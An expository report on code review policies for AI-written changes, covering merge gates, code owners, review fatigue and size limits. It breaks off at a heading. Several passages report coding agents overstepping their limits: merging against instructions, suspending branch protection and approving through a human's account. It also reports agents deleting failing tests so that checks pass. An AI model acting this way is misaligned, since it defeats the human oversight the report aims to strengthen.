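# Review policies that keep human reviewers engaged with AI-generated code changes

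## How code review works and where rules are enforced

In code review, a second person examines a proposed change to a program before it becomes part of the program. Software teams use code review to find mistakes, spread knowledge of the code and make sure that someone besides the author vouches for each change. A team's review policies set how large a change may be, who has to read it and what has to happen before it is accepted. Teams developed most of these rules when people wrote nearly all of the code. Where AI systems write most of it, a person can approve a change in seconds without reading it, and the record of that approval looks the same as one that followed a careful review.

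### From edit to merge

Suppose a developer at an online shop wants to fix how the shop rounds prices. The shop's code sits in a repository, a shared store that keeps every past version. The official version is one line of development within it, usually named main. The developer edits the rounding code in a branch, a parallel copy, rather than in main itself, and saves her work in one or more commits, each a recorded step with its own identifier. Then she submits the branch as a *change*, a proposed set of edits with a description of their purpose. GitHub, the hosting platform whose rules serve as the example here, calls this a pull request.

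According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), either the author or a software tool picks the reviewer. The reviewer opens the *diff*, a line-by-line display of what the change adds and removes, and can comment on single lines, perhaps to ask how the code handles a price of zero. The author answers or adds a commit with revised code, which updates the diff. Each review on GitHub carries one of three decisions: comment, approve or request changes (GitHub, *Pull request reviews*). Only "approve" records consent to merge, called an *approval*. Someone then *merges* the change, which makes the new rounding code part of main.

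No step in this sequence records whether the reviewer read the diff. A reviewer can approve a change without commenting (a *silent approval*). This is weak evidence of neglect, because GitHub reviewers who find the code satisfactory often leave no comments, according to *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026).

### What review is for

Today's code review descends from the formal inspection, which Michael Fagan set out at IBM in 1976. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a paper that argues for giving up human review, lists Fagan's six stages: planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up. Inspections involved meetings and fixed roles, such as moderator, and could take up to three percent of a project's total effort. A lighter practice replaced them, and Bacchelli and Bird popularized the name "modern code review" for it in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges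 Of Modern Code Review*. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) quotes their 2013 definition, which describes the practice as informal, tool-based and regular. Modern code review removed much of the effort, but it also removed the meeting, where an inspector who had not prepared presumably had to sit among colleagues who had. A reviewer can now approve a change by clicking a button without having read the diff.

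Finding defects was the main motivation for code review among the developers and managers whom Bacchelli and Bird studied at Microsoft. But when they classified hundreds of review comments, they found that defects took up less of the discussion than people expected. Czerwonka and colleagues, also writing about Microsoft, reported that 15% of comments pointed to a potential defect, a figure cited in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026). Such figures, which opponents of human review emphasize, don't count the mistakes that programmers avoided because they expected someone to read their code.

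Review also spreads knowledge. A reviewer who has read the new rounding code can fix it when its author is on holiday. One developer told Newman and her co-authors that review was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". In their survey at a large multinational software company, developers were divided on whether AI has eroded this benefit. Of those who answered the question, 43% agreed that review had become less valuable for keeping up an understanding of the code, and 38% disagreed.

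Code review also provides accountability. Through 16 interviews and a set of simulated reviews, Alami and colleagues found that peer review can turn one author's responsibility into a collective one (summarized in Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Plausible Is Not Enough*). Engineers at the software company Salesforce call this the "second-pair-of-eyes guarantee", and Appajodu and Boyapati, in *Scaling Code Reviews*, describe it as eroding under the volume of AI-generated code. Outsiders rely on this accountability too. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, reports on Bashi AI, a London startup that was preparing for SOC 2, an audit of a company's system controls and protection of client data. The audit's criteria call for a company to authorize, test and approve its changes in a controlled way, but do not prescribe review by a second person. Bashi AI chose to offer approval from someone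 other than the author as evidence.

### Merge gates

A *merge gate* is a condition that the software enforces before anyone can merge a change. On GitHub, an administrator creates one by protecting a branch and attaching conditions, which GitHub's *About protected branches* lists. By default, protection only blocks deleting the branch and forcibly overwriting its history; an administrator has to turn on any review requirements. GitHub's newer rulesets offer much the same conditions. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, a team can require a pull request for every edit to main without requiring anyone to approve it.

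Unlike GitHub with its default settings, Gerrit enforces review before a merge. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* compared projects on the two platforms and found about 0.17 reviews per modified file on Gerrit and 0.05 on GitHub. Part of that gap may come from GitHub reviewers who were satisfied with the code and left no record of their review. Even so, the paper's conclusion that a team on GitHub cannot count on the default settings to get its code read seems right.

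The simplest rule requires a set number of people with write permission, meaning permission to alter the repository, to approve a change before it can be merged. A reviewer's request for changes blocks the merge until that reviewer approves. If the reviewer is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss the request.

Requiring a certain number of approvals doesn't ensure that any reviewer knows the code, so GitHub introduced *code owners* in 2017. The team keeps a text file named CODEOWNERS in the repository, and each line assigns files matching a pattern to people or teams. For example, a line might assign everything in the payments folder to the finance engineers. GitHub then requests a review from the owners whenever a change touches their files. Their approval is compulsory only if an administrator requires it, and if a line names several owners, one approval is enough, according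 to GitHub's *About code owners*. The same guide advises teams to assign an owner to the CODEOWNERS file itself, since otherwise a change could rewrite the list without any owner's consent. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (2025) found CODEOWNERS files in only about 7% of GitHub's top-starred repositories, where they mostly covered sensitive items such as build instructions and lists of outside dependencies.

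In February 2026 GitHub made a stricter control, the required reviewer rule, generally available. It lets a team require a set number of approvals from a named group for changes to particular files. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of requiring two reviews from the security team for any change to the code that handles logins.

Other merge requirements involve no human reader. A separate service builds the program and runs its tests on each submitted change, and an administrator can require a pass before merging. A change can meet this requirement without passing the tests, because GitHub also accepts a check with the status "skipped" or "neutral", and any person or program with write permission can set a check's status unless the team has specified which application's report counts. This matters more with coding agents, which are AI programs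 that edit files, run tests and submit changes with little human direction. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* reports that some agents whose code fails the tests get a pass by removing the tests. It advises treating any change that weakens the checks as blocked until somebody justifies it.

An approval covers the code as it stood when the reviewer gave it, but the author could add something different afterwards. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from an open-source security foundation, lists two dangers: buggy code could slip in unreviewed, and an attacker could add hostile code just before the merge. GitHub can therefore record the diff at approval and cancel the approval if the diff later changes. A milder option keeps old approvals but requires the result to be approved by someone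 other than the last person who added code.

Cancelling approvals when a new commit arrives is meant to ensure that a person reviews the final code, but it can also lead to approvals given without reading. At Bashi AI, the rule cancelled 106 approvals on 84 of 332 changes in under three weeks. In 29 of those cases, the new commit had only brought the branch up to date with main. One engineer there described re-approving an unchanged diff as "close to zero effort".

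### Written rules and enforced rules

A handbook may require a colleague's approval for every change, but people still have to remember the rule and choose to follow it, even when they are busy. A merge gate enforces the rule by blocking changes that haven't been approved.

Bashi AI has three engineers, who direct a large number of AI coding sessions. Its records show that until late September 2026, when administrators could merge without an approval, only 103 of 391 merges had both a colleague's approval and a passing test on the exact code merged. Tests had passed before 379 of those merges, so the missing part was nearly always the approval. From 3 October the merge gate also applied to administrators, and all 263 merges into main had both. This was not an experiment, and the team only began working under the rule on 28 September, so its habits changed along with its settings. But habit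 alone is unlikely to explain a rise from about a quarter of merges to all of them.

AI agents did not reliably follow written instructions either. One agent merged two changes despite an explicit instruction to do research and take no action. The team wrote 45 standing corrections for agents to read in later sessions, but 35 existed only as text, and a technical mechanism fully enforced just three.

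Gates also have gaps. GitHub exempts administrators from branch protection by default, and protection covers only the branches a team chooses. Anyone with administrator credentials can also suspend it. During Bashi AI's changeover, agents with those credentials suspended it for individual merges.

No setting can make the gate check who made a decision or what they read. The gate only checks for a record containing an account, a version of the code, a decision and a time. For 71 of the 263 fully gated merges, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through the account of Manji, the technical lead, and he could not establish afterwards which of those decisions had been his. For two other changes, an engineer had approved on one stated condition. GitHub counted each as an ordinary approval, and both changes were merged with the condition unmet. A team can enforce "one colleague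 approves" and, with a suitable check, a maximum number of lines, but it can only ask reviewers to read carefully, even if the handbook calls that a rule.

### What AI authorship alters

A person who writes code by hand has read each line while typing it, so the reviewer is its second reader. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an implicit contract based on this, in which contributors make their changes reviewable and reviewers give them scarce attention in return. An *AI-written change*, one whose code an AI system mostly produced, can break the contract without anyone noticing. The person who submits it is still its *author of record* and answers for it, but may never have looked at it. In that case the reviewer is the first person to read the code, and if he approves it unread, nobody has read it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma,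 Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review.

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 24% of respondents said that, at least half the time, a change's author could not explain or justify it. 49% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 26% said less often. One interviewee said that when he asks an author about a decision in the code, the answer he gets is, "AI just did this and I left it like that." Written descriptions of changes seem to have improved, since 47% said that descriptions now lack needed context less often, while 20% said more often. A change can therefore have a good description but an author who cannot add to it. The survey covers a single company and had a response rate of only 9%, so the direction of the results deserves more weight than the exact percentages.

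Reviewers of AI-written changes often have to work out the intention from the code itself, as practitioners describe in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), whereas with a hand-written change they can ask the author what it was meant to do and check the code against the answer. Reviewers also used to go easier on colleagues with a record of sound work, but one of Newman's interviewees said he now has to give every change the scrutiny he would give an intern's. The software engineer who blogs as ezyang (2025) argues that submitters who have not read the model's output should be made to read it before they and the reviewer spend time discussing it.

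A reviewer in this position is at risk of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes people relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it, and traces the evidence back to aviation and other monitoring work that predates current AI. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when a reviewer accepts a faulty correction because an AI system proposed it. An error of omission is missing a problem that the machine did not flag, which can happen when a reviewer relaxes because an AI reviewer has reported nothing.

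Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 64.9% reported lower initial trust in AI-written changes than in human ones. But automation bias concerns what people check, and someone who distrusts a tool can still approve its work without checking it carefully at the end of a long day. The effort of checking seems to matter a good deal. A review of research on clinical decision support, cited in *Trusting the Tool*, identified that effort as one of the factors that mediate the bias. An explanation attached to a machine's answer reduces over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

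## Why reviewers stop reading closely

Automation bias explains how an individual reviewer can approve a change without checking it, but whole teams also gradually stop reading what they approve for more ordinary reasons. Reviewers have more code than they have time to read, they get used to approving, the code looks right, and the person who submitted it may be unable to answer questions about it. These causes reinforce one another. A reviewer who is behind has little patience for a change that nobody can explain, and good reason to hope that a clean-looking one is sound.

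### More code than reviewing hours

Suppose a team has ten reviewers who each have five hours a week for review and can carefully read 240 lines an hour. Together they can read 12,000 lines a week, which is exactly how much the team writes. Then the weekly volume of code grows to 3.1 times its original size, or 37,200 lines, while the number of reviewers grows from ten to fifteen. To read everything in five hours a week each, they must read 496 lines an hour, a little more than twice the old pace. If they keep to 240 lines an hour, they read 18,000 lines and leave 52% of the code unread. To read all of it at that pace, each reviewer would need ten hours and twenty minutes a week.

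The reading speed and the hours are invented, but the growth factors come from a real company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized firm that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged changes per person within twelve months. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly changes per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and the share that the company labeled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%. The total number of changes grew 3.1 times and the pool of reviewers 1.5 times, so the number of changes per reviewer doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the number of lines per reviewer probably rose by more.

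People reviewed 89% of changes before the surge and 68% by the end. The share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to about 84%. He and colleagues also found that the share of changes with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. Because there were many more changes, the median reviewer silently approved roughly twice as many each month as before, but still commented on only about three.

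Reviewers produced more commented reviews than before, but not enough to keep up with the volume of changes. If 21% of a volume 3.1 times as large received a commented review, the company was producing about 1.7 times as many of these reviews, slightly more than the growth in reviewers would predict. Over the same period, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% of the old volume to 32% of the new one. Part of that increase was due to company policy, since late in the study the company began letting some changes through on machine review and automatic approval. The doubling of silent approvals is closer to the problem that review policies address, though some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading.

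The slowest reviewed changes took longer to merge after the surge. Before it, the slowest tenth of changes that received a commented human review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged changes, the same threshold peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more and more changes bypassed commented review.

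Newman and colleagues asked reviewers how this kind of pressure feels. They first interviewed 24 developers at the multinational they studied, most of them chosen because they were among its most active reviewers, and used the interviews to write a survey. They invited a random sample of people who had recently commented in the company's repositories and kept 2,590 responses. The survey covered strains on reviewers, uses of machine review and remedies that had helped. Only people who had worked before AI-assisted coding were asked about change over time. Most of those questions got roughly 240 to 320 answers each, so most of these comparisons use far fewer than 2,590 responses.

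Keeping up with the volume had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. At least half the time, 41% felt pressure to review faster and 35% reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. These shallow reviews had become more frequent, according to 47%, while 19% said they had become less frequent. Reviewing left 56% more mentally drained than before, while 24% disagreed, and 53% had less patience and focus for it. One interviewee said that authors in a hurry "want an approval, they don't want a review".

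These answers rely on memory, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Still, respondents reported no significant rise in colleagues merging changes before they could review them. Reviewers at this company still reviewed changes, but by their own account less thoroughly.

### Getting used to approving

A reviewer with plenty of time can also stop reading. After twenty sound changes from the same coding agent, the twenty-first seems hardly worth reading, and skipping it usually does no harm, which makes it easier to skip the next one. Psychologists call the fading of a response to a repeated stimulus habituation. Habituation is hard to tell apart from justified trust, because a reviewer who has checked fifty changes and found few faults has some evidence that the agent is reliable and may be right to spend her time elsewhere.

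Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the effect in AIDev, a public dataset of changes that coding agents submitted on GitHub. Their sample was 11,429 reviews, written over about seven months by the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes. They compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half, and found that approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. Between the first tenth of the reviewers' histories and the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines also fell 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Although 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so.

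Easier changes or reviewers becoming more lenient in general could have produced the same rise, so the researchers checked for both. The median size of a change barely moved. In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell from 37.8% of reviews in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' changes rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. The number of agent changes a person had already reviewed also predicted approval better than the calendar date did. This is evidence against better agents as the explanation, because their improvement should track the date. But each reviewer's experience also grows over time, and seven months is a short period in which to separate the two effects.

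Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: earned trust, pressure from a backlog and reflexive approval. They favor reflexive approval, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have approved more while inspecting as closely as before.

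This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the study measures inspection by comments, which satisfied reviewers often omit. Better code would therefore also lead the same reviewers to approve more and comment less. All the agents received updates during 2025, and the study didn't measure code quality, as its authors acknowledge. Of the four agents the study reports separately, only GitHub Copilot shows a clear rise, of 9.1 percentage points. For the other three, the margin of error includes no change. The median wait for a reviewer's response grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests a queue but doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

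A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), tested whether the wording of reviews changes before the decisions do, which would give teams an early warning. The results were mixed. Standard vocabulary measures did not detect the drift, but a method that compares the meaning of whole sentences found gradual changes in each reviewer's style. The paper also confirms the rise in approvals, but this adds little evidence because it uses the same 400 reviewers and 11,429 reviews. The two papers show that reviewers' behavior changed, but neither measured the quality of the code, so they can't show whether the change was a mistake.

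### Code that looks right

When people write code carelessly, it often has odd names, a missing test or a vague description, and reviewers slow down when they see these signs. An AI system can produce tidy names, a full set of tests and a fluent description for code that does the wrong thing, so a reviewer who relies on those signs gets no warning and doesn't notice that the warning is missing.

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 27% of respondents encountered subtly incorrect code at least half the time. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 40% encountered it more often and 26% less often. One interviewee described an "insidious" change to an email program. The AI system fixed the reported problem but introduced a new fault in the way everyone almost always viewed mail, and the team realized this only after the merge. Tests would have missed this fault unless somebody had thought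 to check ordinary mail viewing as well as the repair.

Reviewers know that AI-written code can look clean and still be wrong. When Rahman and colleagues asked about safeguards for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 62.5% of respondents said they check more actively for this reason, for instance by running the code themselves or working through unusual inputs. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, they asked the same practitioners matched questions about human-written and AI-written changes. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI-written change and 19.4% a human-written one. For AI-written code, 55.2% considered their own reasoning through the critical cases sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5% for human-written code.

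But reasoning through the critical cases is slow, and the reviewers in the worked example have half as much time per line as they used to. What people say they require also differs from what they do under pressure. *Plausible Is Not Enough* summarizes an experiment by Singh and colleagues, who showed 385 developers a proposed revision, labeled it as human or AI work, and varied how complex the code was. The label had no detectable effect on what the developers accepted, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was harder to follow. If that carries over to whole changes, making the code easier to follow will do more to keep bad code out than telling reviewers that an AI system wrote it.

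### Authors who cannot explain their changes

A reviewer can ask a question such as "why does this skip the cache?" in ten seconds, and a good answer from the author can save half an hour of tracing through files. Without an answer, the reviewer has to trace through the files or drop the question.

In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 42% of respondents said they spent extra time understanding poorly explained changes more often than before AI-assisted coding, while 25% said they did so less often. Similarly, 56% agreed that they put more effort into verifying that a change addressed the right problem, and 15% disagreed. Some code authors had begun passing each review comment to their coding agent and returning with whatever it produced. One interviewee, who had tried unsuccessfully to coach an agent through such an author, described the result as "zero responsibility on the authors".

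GitHub records contain traces of the same shift. Duma and colleagues classified human comments on code changes in projects that received both agent-written and human-written work. On agent-written changes, 26% of these comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failing style check, compared with 1.6% on human-written changes. A person who writes such a comment is clearly involved, but may be managing the agent rather than judging its code.

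The survey does not support the bleakest version of this account. Asked how often authors failed to address their comments, 31% of respondents said less often than before and 24% said more often. Respondents also said they less often felt an author was wasting their time. The interviewees had complained of the opposite. Newman and colleagues suggest the difference arose because they interviewed senior people with very heavy review loads. Perhaps most reviewers rarely deal with an author who cannot explain anything, while a few experts deal with several a week. Such authors give those experts a reason to stop reviewing. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, unclear ownership led 29.3% of reviewers to pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the share for human-written changes.

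### How often people review AI-written changes

Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 agent-written changes in popular GitHub projects and found that 61.4% had no recorded review. AI reviewers alone handled another 22.7%, and a person visibly took part in reviewing only 15.9%.

Much of this seems to reflect differences between the projects. In projects that also had human-written changes in the sample, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent-written changes and 30.8% of the human-written ones. The form of the review differed more. Of the reviewed changes, 8.1% of the agent-written ones and 25.2% of the human-written ones had only human reviewers. The study counts a change without comments as unreviewed, even if someone approved it.

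*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) also starts from AIDev but finds a very large gap in human review between changes made with and without AI. It separates changes that people submitted with AI help from changes that an agent submitted through its own account, and adds 174,567 changes with no recorded AI use from the same projects and months. Among merged changes that people submitted with AI help, 79.0% drew no comment or review from anyone except the author and bots, compared with 19.8% for human-only changes.

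The contrast was sharpest among newcomers, who owned no code in the project beforehand. When they used AI, 11,817 of their 13,618 merged changes (87%) received no outside response, and the average merge took about four hours. Newcomers who worked without AI waited 3.7 days on average and received more reviews per change than established contributors did. Gao and colleagues suspect that people use AI for a project's easy tasks, which would justify a light review, but they did not check how hard the tasks were.

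The study's own figures suggest another explanation. Of the 4,751 merged changes submitted from an agent's account, only 83 received no human response. If reviewers were indifferent to AI-written code, these changes should have received the least attention. The reason is probably how the study counts outside readers. When an agent's account submits the change, the person who requested the work counts as an outside reader. When she submits the same code under her own name, she counts as the author, and the study doesn't record her reading. The 79% therefore measures how often no second person responded in writing, not how often nobody read the code. That is still a problem for a team that depends on second readers.

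Definitions also explain why two studies of overlapping projects found such different review rates for human-written changes. Duma and colleagues counted review comments and saw a person taking part in about 31% of cases. Gao and colleagues counted any comment or review and saw an outside response to about 80% of merged changes. A claim that "most AI code goes unreviewed" can rest on either method, so its meaning depends on how review is defined.

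A few heavy users can also dominate such totals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), which argues for auditing whether developers understand what they build, analyzed open-source projects from 224 organizations with notable AI work. It compared the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters to June 2026, covering between 54,000 and 162,000 merged changes a quarter. It counted a change as reviewed if someone other than the author had submitted a formal review. The review rate stayed at about 80% for changes without detected AI use and was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with it. But the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor.

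A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one developer submits 200 AI-written changes and her colleagues review half of them. Nine others submit ten each, and their colleagues review eight out of ten. Counted by change, the team has reviewed 172 of 290, or 59%. Averaged across the ten contributors, the rate is 77%. In the data from Bodkin and colleagues, the shortfall seems to come from people who submit many changes, while a typical contributor who uses AI has their changes reviewed about as often as anyone else. Consistent with this, accounts that merged 300 or more changes in a quarter, usually through automation, had a review rate of about 50% in early 2024 and below 30% later. (In projects that were active throughout, the later rate was about 40%.) A team looking for its unreviewed changes should probably begin with its most prolific submitters.

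The depth of review fell for all changes. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had dropped to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with detected AI use, and to 46% for the rest. The second group surely contains some AI-written code, because the researchers could detect AI use only where it left a trace. Growth in the amount of code explains part of the drop. A typical regular contributor's output rose by 183%, and a reviewer who writes the same number of comments on nearly three times as many lines makes about two thirds fewer comments per line. The figures are therefore compatible with reviewers working as hard as ever but reading far more code, much like the fifteen reviewers who have to read 496 lines an hour.

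### What happened to the code

At the company that He and colleagues studied, there was little sign after merging that reviewers were missing more faults. Reverts, which remove a merged change, declined slightly as a share of all changes. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository in the week after merging an AI-written change than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so the extra bug fixes seem to reflect more activity overall rather than more faults.

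Reviewers at the company didn't neglect AI-written changes compared with others, either. The researchers compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. After the doubling target, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments, took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, and were no less likely to get a human review. This counts against the idea that people stop paying attention when they see that an AI system wrote the code. It is little evidence about the effect of review load, since a comparison within one month cannot detect a loss of attention that affects every change in that month. By the end of the study, the comparison group had also shrunk to about a tenth of all changes, and the company's labels may have put safer work in the AI-written group.

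A flat revert rate is hard to interpret. People revert a change only if they notice a fault and prefer removing the change to patching it, and AI tools have made patching easier. An undiscovered security hole causes no revert, and neither does a third copy of an existing function. Reverts also lag behind the changes they undo, so when the number of changes is growing quickly, dividing this month's reverts by this month's changes understates the revert rate.

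Even if the flat rate is a fair picture of quality, it doesn't show that human review was still working. Machine review had spread to 84% of changes and may have caught what people missed. Or human review may never have prevented many reverts, in which case the rate would have stayed flat even if every reviewer had stopped reading. To find out whether close human review prevents faults, a researcher would need to assign changes at random to close or light human review and then count the faults that reached users. None of these studies did that, and He and colleagues claim only that they found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality.

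Reverts also don't measure how well review serves its other purposes, such as teaching. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% said their exchanges with authors now felt less like opportunities for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee said he no longer trained engineers through review and had become "just a pass through back to these LLMs".

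## Limits on the size of a change

A reviewer who has too much to read can ask for smaller changes. A *size limit* makes this a rule by having software flag, block or require extra review for any change above a set number of lines or files. The rule is easy to automate because a program can count the lines in a diff.

### How a size limit works

The check runs whenever someone submits a change or adds a commit to it, and it has four steps:

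1. List the files in the diff and drop any that the team excludes, such as generated files.
2. Count the remaining lines, or the files themselves.
3. Compare the count with the threshold.
4. If the count is too high, warn the author, demand a justification, add a reviewer or block the merge.

Whether a change is within the limit depends heavily on which lines the team counts. Suppose the limit is 400 lines and an agent adds loyalty points to the online shop. The change has 400 lines of source code, 250 lines of tests and 500 lines of generated files, which a tool writes from another file. It is within the limit if the team counts only source code, but exceeds it if the team also counts tests or generated files.

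| What the team counts | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Source code only | 400 | Passes |
| Source code and tests | 650 | Fails |
| Source code and generated files | 900 | Fails |
| Everything | 1,150 | Fails |

The source code alone is exactly 400 lines, so it passes this limit but would fail a rule for changes "under 400 lines". The count also depends on how a team treats deletions. If the 400 lines consist of 300 additions and 100 deletions, a team that counts only additions gets 300, and one that subtracts deletions gets 200. Silverstone wrote *Managing Large Pull Requests* for users of LinearB, a product that tracks developers' work. The guide calls a change large if it exceeds 400 net lines, 500 lines of cumulative edits or ten files.

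The choice of what to exclude also affects how authors behave. Counting tests gives an author near the limit a reason to leave them out, but if they are excluded, an agent can add 2,000 lines of tests that nobody feels obliged to read, and a change that deletes inconvenient tests looks smaller than it is. Excluding generated files is sensible as long as someone can rerun the tool and compare the output. Otherwise an author could put hand-written code in a file marked as generated. The list of exclusions needs an owner, as the CODEOWNERS file does.

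Teams also differ in how they handle a change that is too large. LinearB's software alerts the author and can add a reviewer, but its AI review never prevents a merge. By contrast, Herrington writes in *The Model Fills the Envelope. You Have to Shrink It* that his team automatically closes every change above a ceiling. The team chose the size at which its own delivery records showed slower work and more rework. He doesn't give the number, but he suggests 500 lines for teams without such records. He favors automatic closing because engineers dislike telling a colleague that a change is too big and avoid it if they can. However, legitimate large changes, such as renaming something throughout the code, then need exceptions, and someone has to decide who gets them.

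### Where 200 to 400 lines comes from

Size limits are older than AI-written code. Fagan's inspection procedure of 1976 covered up to 250 lines at a time, according to *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, a book by Jason Cohen, the founder of Smart Bear Software. The common advice to review no more than 200 to 400 lines comes from a study in the same book. Smart Bear carried out the study at Cisco and finished it in May 2006.

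According to Smart Bear's own summary on the website CMCrossroads, 50 developers of MeetingPlace, Cisco's teleconferencing software, spent ten months reviewing every change before it entered the shared code, and a gate enforced this. They used Code Collaborator, a review tool that Smart Bear sold, which recorded the lines under review, the hours spent and the defects logged. The study covered 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines. Cohen told Dr. Dobb's that this was production code and that the reviewers held no meetings and printed nothing out.

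Smart Bear measured how well a review worked by its defect density, the number of defects reviewers found per 1,000 lines. Density fell sharply once a review exceeded 200 lines, so the company called 200 a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. It also advised reviewers to read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes.

The evidence comes from fewer reviews than the total of 2,500 suggests. Conley read the full chapter and reports in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* that the researchers did not fully trust the tool's defect records. They instead picked 300 reviews at random and counted defects from the discussions, where a defect was any code change that wouldn't have happened without the review. Reviewers found no defects in 61% of these reviews, which leaves about 117 in which they found at least one.

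Density is also an awkward measure for comparing changes of different sizes. One defect found in a 20-line change gives a density of 50 per 1,000 lines, but reviewers must find 50 defects in a 1,000-line change to reach the same density. Very high densities are therefore much easier to reach in small changes, however well people review. Conley also quotes the study's statement that reviewers found defects at a constant rate per hour "regardless of external factors", and he reports no clear link between the size of a review and reading speed. Density is defects per hour divided by lines per hour, so if neither depended on size, density couldn't depend on it either. These two findings therefore don't fit neatly with a link between size and density.

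The number of defects found per line may depend more on reading speed than on the size of the change. A reviewer who finds 15 defects in an hour reports 75 per 1,000 lines if she read 200 lines, and 15 per 1,000 if she read 1,000. If so, a size limit helps because people rarely spend the several hours that a large change needs.

Defect density also can't distinguish clean code from careless reviewing. In about 15% of the reviews, authors had annotated their changes beforehand, and reviewers found almost nothing wrong with these changes. Smart Bear attributed this to better code, since authors catch mistakes while explaining themselves. To support this, it examined 300 such reviews and found that reviewers often argued with the notes. Conley suspected that the notes had made the reviewers less critical. For large changes, Smart Bear attributed the same low density to worse reviewing. It may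 have been right in both cases, but defect density alone can't establish that.

A study of one company's developers reading human-written code in SmartBear's own tool can't justify blocking a 401-line change today, and SmartBear also uses the study to advertise the tool. The limit on concentration probably still applies, because people are unlikely to read attentively for longer than they did in 2006. At the careful pace of 240 lines an hour from the earlier example, a 400-line change takes an hour and forty minutes. The number of faults per line and how easily a reader spots them depend on how the code was produced, and AI-written code that looks clean may need slower reading. A limit in the hundreds of lines is a reasonable starting point, which a team can adjust using its own records.

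### Later evidence on size

Later research mostly agrees that people review small changes better. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites Baum and colleagues, who found reviews more effective on smaller changes, and dos Santos and Nunes, who found that size harmed every measure of effectiveness they considered. It also cites findings that larger changes receive more comments and go through more rounds of revision. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a project in which tasks that altered more code led to more corrections during review. Larger changes can receive more comments and still be reviewed less effectively, because a reviewer may write more comments in total but fewer per line.

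Teams also limit the size of changes to speed up review, but the evidence conflicts on whether smaller changes move faster. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) quotes a GitHub study that found shorter changes get faster reviews. It also cites a study of 97,463 changes that could not establish that changes with more lines took longer to close.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, measured size in files. They followed 330,343 changes in 182 GitHub projects and checked whether their files later appeared in bug fixes. Changes of around ten files had the lowest rate. Very small and very large changes both had higher rates, which conflicts with LinearB's advice to aim for five files or fewer. The researchers suggest that a tiny change may not give a reviewer enough context. Another possibility is that people often make tiny changes to code that breaks a lot anyway.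 The measure is loose, since even among files listed first in a change, 56.7% later appeared in a bug fix, some of them presumably through ordinary upkeep of busy files.

The same study found that each additional file in a change lowered the odds of any one file receiving a comment by about 8.7%. If a file in a ten-file change had a 30% chance of a comment, its chance in a twenty-file change would be about 15%. But files that received comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, so the study doesn't show that the missing comments would have prevented bugs.

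An experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, summarized by Rahman, Codabux and Roy, gives stronger evidence that attention declines during a review. Its 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file of a change than in the last, and they spent much less time on the later files. This supports keeping changes short, although reviewers could also start with the riskiest file instead of using the default alphabetical order. None of these results shows a number of lines at which reviewing suddenly fails, and none comes from comparing teams with and without a size limit.

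### LLVM's 150-line draft

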